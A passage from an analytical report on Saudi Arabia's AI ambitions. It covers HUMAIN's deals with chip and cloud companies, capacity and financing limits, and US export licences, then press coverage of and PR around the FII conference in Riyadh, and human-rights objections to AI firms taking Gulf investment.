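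Gomez said the foreign country would have "sovereignty over it". That sovereignty would only be legal, because the host would still control the electricity supply, the cables and the land around the building. A government might accept that risk for a tax archive, which it can copy elsewhere, but not for an AI system that its hospitals use every hour.

### The speakers' Saudi deals

Most of these companies had a Saudi deal before their executives spoke, or got one soon afterwards.

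| Company and speaker | Saudi arrangement | Announced | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud (Porat) | AI hub with the PIF | October 2024 | Partnership |
| Groq (Ross) | Data centre for running AI models | Before February 2025 | Contract, operating since February 2025 |
| AMD (Guido) | $10 billion agreement with HUMAIN, later a joint venture with Cisco | May 2025 | First systems running, most capacity planned |
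| Oracle (Sicilia) | $14 billion of investment over ten years | May 2025 | Stated intention |
| Nvidia (Puri, 2024) | More than 18,000 chips for HUMAIN, with plans for 500 megawatts | May 2025 | Chip purchase agreement, larger plan |
| Qualcomm (Amon) | 200 megawatts of AI chips for HUMAIN | October 2025 | HUMAIN chosen as first customer, deliveries unclear |
| Cohere (Gomez) | At least 50 megawatts of HUMAIN's capacity | July 2026 | Agreement, due by late 2027 |

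Al Majalla's *HUMAIN* describes the AMD and Nvidia agreements. Groq began operating in the kingdom 51 days after signing its contract, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia is pioneering the data center embassy model*, which is quick for a data centre. Gomez's deal came a little over eight months after his speech. Fitzgerald (2026) reported its size and date in *Canada's Gulf investment ties deepen with Humain AI collaboration*. Hemmadi (2026) reported in *Cohere lands compute and development deal with Saudi Arabia’s AI firm Humain* that the companies had not disclosed the financial terms.

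Stephen Schwarzman of Blackstone told the 2025 conference that the best opportunities were in data centres and AI, and that power would be in short supply. During the conference, Blackstone's data centre company AirTrunk signed a $3 billion agreement with HUMAIN to build a campus.

Attias said of the 2025 conference that "very concrete deals are signed", though some were firmer than others. Aramco announced that it would take a large minority stake in HUMAIN, but it had signed only a non-binding term sheet, as the Saudi business daily Al-Eqtisadiah (2026) pointed out. The deal went through a year later.

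### HUMAIN a year later

By September 2026, Amin was telling Martin that HUMAIN was no longer "a PowerPoint". The best evidence is Evertiq's *AMD Instinct AI infrastructure goes live in Saudi Arabia* (2026), which reports that AMD's systems were running and serving customers. The partners planned to add up to 250 megawatts from 2027 and reach up to 1 gigawatt by 2030. *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco* (Combs, 2026) reports that Amazon's Saudi cloud project was also ready to launch in 2026.

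There seems to be no public total for the capacity HUMAIN has running. Adding up its announcements would give a misleading total because the same megawatts could be counted three times: when a builder announces a building's capacity, when a chip company announces the capacity of the chips that will go into it, and when a customer announces the capacity it will rent.

The plans that have completion dates are much smaller than HUMAIN's target, now 3 gigawatts by 2030. HUMAIN and the developer DataVolt are building 100 megawatts of capacity at Oxagon, an industrial zone on the Red Sea, with the first due in late 2027. Nexithon Technologies describes a 250-megawatt construction contract with the Saudi company Al Moammar Information Systems. Even if HUMAIN had 500 megawatts running by the end of 2027, it would have to add more than 800 megawatts a year to reach 3 gigawatts by the end of 2030.

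Amin said his entire capacity was "sold before it's deployed", which is believable for the early sites. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that 50 of the 84 megawatts of Nvidia capacity HUMAIN announced in October 2026 are for an American customer it did not name. But selling the first few hundred megawatts is easier than selling 3,000, and Amin said he was holding back construction until he had customers, because lenders ask who the customers are.

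Money is the other constraint. At Amin's price, 3 gigawatts would cost $33 billion to $36 billion, apparently excluding chips. Abdel Azim (2026) reported in *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection* that Aramco is paying about $2.6 billion in cash for its 49% stake and the PIF is keeping 51%. Amin wants shareholders to provide 30% of the financing, or about $10 billion, so Aramco's cash is roughly a quarter of their share. Fortune (2026) reported that HUMAIN was seeking outside investors for a $2.5 billion fund while the PIF was trying to curb its capital spending.

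In November 2026 the kingdom's National Infrastructure Fund agreed to lend HUMAIN up to $667 million. Of this, $373 million is for substations and power lines that could serve 1 gigawatt of computing equipment, and the rest is for chips that use about 25 megawatts. Building the grid first is sensible, because connections take a long time and chips go out of date, but most of this money will not add any computing power soon.

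HUMAIN also trails the leaders by much more in making AI than in hosting it. Amin said that the company used about 4,000 chips to create Allam, its Arabic language model, and that OpenAI has hundreds of thousands. To make up for this, he plans to offer other companies' open models and make HUMAIN a "Switzerland" between the United States and China. HUMAIN has already built one platform on an open model from the Chinese company MiniMax.

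### Export licences and rivals

The US government can stop most of this, because American companies design nearly all the chips HUMAIN wants. In May 2025 Trump rescinded the Biden administration's "Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion", a set of detailed controls on chip exports, according to Phenomenal World's *Nvidia in the Gulf* (2026). But older rules still required exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Saudi Arabia, and by October 2025 the US government had not publicly approved HUMAIN's large Nvidia order.

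At the 2025 conference Amin said he was confident of getting approval. He had given American officials detailed guarantees, including a promise not to buy equipment from the Chinese company Huawei (Bloomberg, *Saudi AI Chief Vows to Avoid Huawei Tech*, 2025). On 19 November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved a first batch, authorising HUMAIN to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips. At 3.1 kilowatts each, these would use about 110 megawatts, less than 4% of the 2030 target. It isn't clear how much more the department has approved since, or how many of the chips have arrived.

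Third place may be open, since Europe is well behind on building data centres, as the Baker Institute (2026), a policy research centre at Rice University in Texas, noted. But Al-Monitor (2025) pointed to fierce competition from the United Arab Emirates, which started investing in AI years before Saudi Arabia. The Emirati company G42 received a US authorisation of the same size on the same day. It is building a campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. In 2025, G42 and its partners, including OpenAI, said that the first 200 megawatts would open in 2026. This first phase is twice the size of what HUMAIN and DataVolt are now building at Oxagon, and is due about a year earlier.

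## How the press covered technology leaders in Riyadh

Saudi agents killed Jamal Khashoggi, a Washington Post columnist and critic of the crown prince, in the kingdom's Istanbul consulate on 2 October 2018, three weeks before that year's conference. Bank and fund chiefs withdrew from the conference, as did Uber's Dara Khosrowshahi, Google Cloud's Diane Greene and media partners including Bloomberg, CNN, CNBC and the Financial Times. Larry Fink of BlackRock and Stephen Schwarzman of Blackstone were back in 2019. In 2021 the US government published its assessment that Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman had approved an operation to capture or kill Khashoggi. The prince denies ordering the killing. Western executives kept coming after the assessment was published. The organisers' advance list for 2025, as TradeArabia printed it, included Fink, Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan and Google's Ruth Porat.

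### Six reports of Musk's interview

Six outlets' reports on Musk's 22-minute interview in 2024 focused on very different subjects, so what readers learned about it depended heavily on which report they read. Six articles are far too few to show how the press in general treated him.

Bloomberg (2024) treated Musk's appearance as news about his relationship with his hosts. In 2018 he had tweeted that he was considering taking Tesla private and had "funding secured", and he later testified that the PIF had wanted to do the deal. Investors sued, and the case made public text messages in which Musk told Al-Rumayyan "I'm sorry, but we cannot work together" and Al-Rumayyan answered "It's up to you Elon". In 2023 a jury cleared Musk of defrauding investors. Al-Rumayyan sat in the front row for the interview, and Bloomberg concluded that the two sides had reconciled. That seems right, although a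 video call took Musk very little effort. Bloomberg did not mention his estimate of the odds of AI going badly, the robots, the US election or xAI. It also said the interview was on a Thursday, but it took place on a Tuesday.

Fortune was the outlet that covered Musk's fundraising. In *Elon Musk says there's a 10% to 20% chance*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) noted that xAI had raised $6 billion that year at a valuation of $24 billion and was reportedly in talks to raise more at about $40 billion. Musk could consistently warn about AI and raise money for xAI, since he said he founded it to build a safer kind of AI, but the headline suggests a conflict by saying he gave the warning "even while he raises billions". A better criticism is that he had a financial interest in the warning, because he was selling shares in the company he presented as the safer alternative.

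Fortune didn't mention the Tesla feud, Trump, "woke" AI or the fact that xAI already had a Saudi investor. Prince Alwaleed bin Talal and his company Kingdom Holding, in which the PIF owns about 17%, had joined xAI's $6 billion round in May 2024. So had Valor Equity Partners and Andreessen Horowitz, whose founders Antonio Gracias and Ben Horowitz also spoke in Riyadh that week. Kingdom Holding invested again in December, alongside funds from Qatar, Oman and Abu Dhabi. Early in 2026 HUMAIN, a PIF company, put $3 billion into xAI. SpaceX took over xAI shortly afterwards, and HUMAIN's stake became SpaceX shares.

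A report by the news agency AFP, carried by the Malaysian newspaper The Star, led on Musk's view that AI was "woke", or politically biased, and on his support for Donald Trump. It was the only one of the six reports to mention the endorsement, which came a week before the presidential election and was probably the bigger story for most readers. It left out his odds, the robots, xAI's fundraising, the feud and his dates, including his view that AI might match any human within two years.

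The National led with risk and regulation, opening its article with technology leaders stressing the need for "balanced regulatory measures". That describes the position of Masayoshi Son, whom the article quoted, but not that of Musk, who complained that regulation was a "slow strangulation" of American growth. The headline gave Musk's estimate of 10 to 20% as 20%. The National also reported that Son expected superintelligence "within eight years", just above a quotation in which he said 2035. The article left out the feud, "woke" AI and xAI's fundraising.

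The two Saudi newspapers led with robots. Arab News mentioned the existential threat but not the odds. Saudi Gazette's *Elon Musk predicts a future with billions of humanoid robots* (2024) softened the threat to "potential challenges", though it kept Musk's complaint about political correctness. Neither newspaper mentioned Trump, the feud or xAI's fundraising. Both printed identical quotations about birth rates and Mars, so they probably worked from a common text. The quoted wording isn't reliable, since Arab News has Musk saying of the threat that "we need to address it seriously", while Fortune and The National both have "something we should be paying close attention to".

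Arab News belongs to the Saudi Research and Media Group, a Riyadh company with close ties to the royal family, and Saudi Gazette belongs to the Saudi publisher Okaz. The National belongs to a company owned by Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed, vice-president of the United Arab Emirates. Saudi newspapers can't criticise the crown prince, but ownership may not explain the three papers' omissions, because Fortune and AFP also left out the feud, and Bloomberg and AFP also left out the odds. None of the six mentions Khashoggi or human rights in the kingdom, the most sensitive subject.

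### Coverage of the 2025 conference

Days before the 2025 conference, Bloomberg's *Saudi Arabia's New Pitch to Wall Street* (2025) described the kingdom's turn from Neom, a planned $500 billion city, to AI. The crown prince had unveiled Neom at the first conference in 2017, as a city with more robots than people. Schwarzman and Son sat beside him and quickly praised it. Their praise for that earlier plan is useful context for what executives said about Saudi data centres in 2025.

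Arab News' *Riyadh takes center stage in shaping the future of investment* (2025) reported the same change of emphasis, citing Attias's figure that 52% of speakers were in technology, which would be nearly 340 people. The article doesn't define "tech", and the share could change a lot depending on whether it includes people who only invest in software.

Al Majalla's *FII draws up roadmap for responsible investment and AI* (2025) was mostly favourable, but less deferential than one might expect from a magazine in the same group as Arab News. It said the PIF had relied too much on mega-projects, some of them delayed, and that the conference's value would depend on the gap between "public relations fanfare" and execution. It also put the deals at $70 billion, while the institute's figure was $50 billion.

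OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, made news mainly because the company had just restructured and struck a new deal with Microsoft. Reuters's *OpenAI CFO says Microsoft deal boosts capital raising efficiency* (Maccioni and Ramadan, 2025) reported her saying that the deal made raising capital much less complex. Yahoo Finance's *OpenAI Restructure Paves Way for IPO and AI Spending Spree* (2025) quoted her calling OpenAI "finally almost just Normal Co." Both placed her in Riyadh without naming the conference, though the Reuters report had little room for context in its two sentences. The omission mattered because she was discussing how to raise money as a guest of the man who runs the Saudi sovereign wealth fund.

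The FII Institute chose a different remark for its press release, the one about the kingdom being an exciting place for data centres. Entrepreneur followed the release closely, but it attributed Groq's Jonathan Ross's claim that compute is the fourth great resource to "experts", which made the claim sound more authoritative.

### Promotion in the United States

American law requires people who do political or publicity work for a foreign principal to register with the Justice Department and report what they did. Those registered to work for the institute include Richard Attias & Associates, a New York company. Attias founded the company and also chairs the institute's executive committee, so he is on both sides of the contract. The company's *Supplemental Statement* (2025) reports that the institute paid it $5.64 million in the six months to July 2025, and that it spent exactly that amount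 on unnamed "event contractors".

The programme filed with this statement, the FII Institute's *Invest with Purpose* (2025), is for a summit in Miami Beach in February 2025, not for Riyadh. It lists an address by President Trump and a session called "Saudi Arabia's AI Revolution" with the kingdom's communications minister. According to the session's description, Saudi Arabia "has become the textbook" for developing a national AI mindset. The topic was how other leaders can be similarly successful, and apparently not whether the strategy works. The programme also lists Friar, who spoke in Riyadh eight months later, on a panel about AI infrastructure with the heads of two Saudi companies.

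The statement lists Friar, Schmidt, Horowitz and Trump among the people the company contacted by phone about "event programming". The entries are dated the first day of the summit, and one is for Attias himself, so somebody seems to have copied the speaker list into the form.

A second registrant, the public relations firm Prosek Partners, deals with journalists. Its *Supplemental Statement* (2025), filed that February, lists the institute as a client, and its *Supplemental Statement* (2026) shows that the institute was still a client in August 2026. In late August 2025, the firm emailed dozens of journalists at Bloomberg, CNBC, the Financial Times, The Wall Street Journal, Reuters and elsewhere about a New York breakfast ahead of the Riyadh conference, as it reported to the Justice Department. In the invitation, Prosek Partners (2025) promised "exclusive media invitees" a first look at an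 institute report and an update from Attias. The firm also pitched Attias as a podcast guest, a conference speaker and a markets commentator, according to its *Supplemental Statement* (2025) for the first half of the year.

In an August 2025 email, Prosek Partners described the institute as "a global nonprofit" with the mission "Impact on Humanity". This is accurate but incomplete, because the PIF was the founding partner of the Miami summit and the PIF's governor chairs the institute.

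In September Prosek Partners emailed a news organisation, inviting it to become a "media contributor" in Riyadh. The benefits included a studio booth close to the speakers, panel moderator roles for its anchors, two passes for editors-in-chief or senior executives, and early access to announcements. An outlet could decline and still send reporters. In the email, Prosek asked for neither payment nor a say over coverage, and business conferences often make similar offers. But a news organisation whose anchor moderates a panel is taking part in the event it covers.

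Bloomberg, CNN and CNBC pulled out in 2018, but all three had staff moderating in Miami in 2025. *FII Riyadh 2025* (Privé, 2025) reports that CNN's Becky Anderson also led a panel in Riyadh that year with executives from Google, Oracle and HUMAIN. It is hard to tell whether any of this affects coverage. Bloomberg and Fortune published the two most pointed reports of Musk's interview, and the institute evidently didn't hold that against them, since journalists from both moderated in Miami four months later. Fortune held its own Global Forum in Riyadh on 26 and 27 October 2025, just as the institute's conference was starting.

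### Which AI developers took part

The table leaves out companies that mainly sell chips or cloud services, and investors.

| Year | Developers and speakers |
|---|---|
| 2023 | Stability AI (Emad Mostaque), Google (Laurence Moroney) |
| 2024 | xAI (Elon Musk, by video), Google (Ruth Porat), you.com (Richard Socher); the draft programme also lists 01.AI (Kai-Fu Lee), Liquid AI (Ramin Hasani) and SandboxAQ (Jack Hidary) |
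| 2025 | OpenAI (Sarah Friar), Google (Ruth Porat), Cohere (Aidan Gomez), World Labs (Fei-Fei Li), HUMAIN (Tareq Amin), Intelligent Internet (Emad Mostaque) |

In 2025 Google sent Ruth Porat and OpenAI sent Sarah Friar, both finance executives. They suited an audience of investors, but neither was the obvious person to ask about AI alignment.

Published accounts of the three conferences don't seem to mention a speaker from Anthropic, but the company may still have attended. The FII Institute marked its 2024 programme "not final", and the programme seems to list only Diamandis for the session on the future of AI, although Musk also appeared in it. Some sessions were also closed to the press.

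### The human rights objection and the replies

Human Rights Watch published *The Man Who Bought the World*, a report critical of the PIF, in November 2024, three weeks after Musk's interview. The group argued that the fund, which the crown prince chairs, had facilitated and benefited from human rights abuses, and that its foreign investments help to launder the country's reputation. One example in the report concerns Khashoggi, whose killers travelled on planes belonging to a company that the PIF had taken over.

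The report was about the fund's business in general, but the argument extends to AI executives. By appearing in Riyadh they make the host look respectable, and if their companies then take its money, they have a reason not to offend it. The institute does use their names and compliments to promote the kingdom, which is good evidence for the first claim. The second is harder to show, since a company that keeps quiet to please an investor is unlikely to disclose its reason. Saudi groups can't easily make these criticisms themselves. ICNL's *Saudi Arabia*, a survey of the law on civil society, describes extensive government interference in local associations and a ban on branches of foreign ones.

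Attias more or less gave the institute's answer when he opened a day of the 2025 conference by saying that the world needed to "decouple prosperity from politics". This is a strange request at an event that a state fund launched to advance the state's plans.

Fink made a better argument in Riyadh in April 2019, six months after the killing. He said bad press about a place was often a reason to go there and invest, because the things people don't talk about are the most frightening. Such engagement might do some good, and Saudi women have gained some freedoms since 2018. But Amnesty International counted at least 345 executions in the kingdom in 2024, the most it had recorded there in decades. Investors may not have affected that number. The boycott lasted about a year, so nobody knows what a longer one would have done.

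Friar replied by telling the conference that OpenAI's work with foreign governments could strengthen US soft power, Maccioni and Ramadan reported. The usual reasoning is that these countries will buy AI from somebody, and the US government would rather they didn't buy it from China. Even if this is right, it doesn't address the concern of Human Rights Watch, which was about what the Saudi government does to people, not whose software it uses. OpenAI also has Gulf money behind it. Economy Middle East lists the Abu Dhabi investment company MGX among the first equity funders of Stargate, OpenAI's data centre venture.

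Anthropic's position on Gulf investment has shifted. In 2024, when the bankrupt crypto exchange FTX was selling its Anthropic shares, Anthropic ruled out Saudi buyers on national security grounds, according to CNBC. In July 2025, WIRED published an internal message from its chief executive, Dario Amodei, saying that Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He admitted that this would probably enrich dictators and said he wasn't thrilled about it, but he thought that never letting a bad person benefit from the company's success was "a pretty difficult principle to run a business on".

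Amodei argued that the Gulf had $100 billion or more to invest, and that Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier without that money. He still opposed building large training clusters in the region because they could give authoritarian governments military power, which he thought a purely financial stake would not do. The distinction is sensible, but the case for taking the money depends on the world being better off with Anthropic at the frontier, and every AI company believes that about itself. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund invested in September 2025 and MGX in February 2026. Amodei had warned his staff that such investors could gain some influence even without formal control, because the company would want their money again in the next round.
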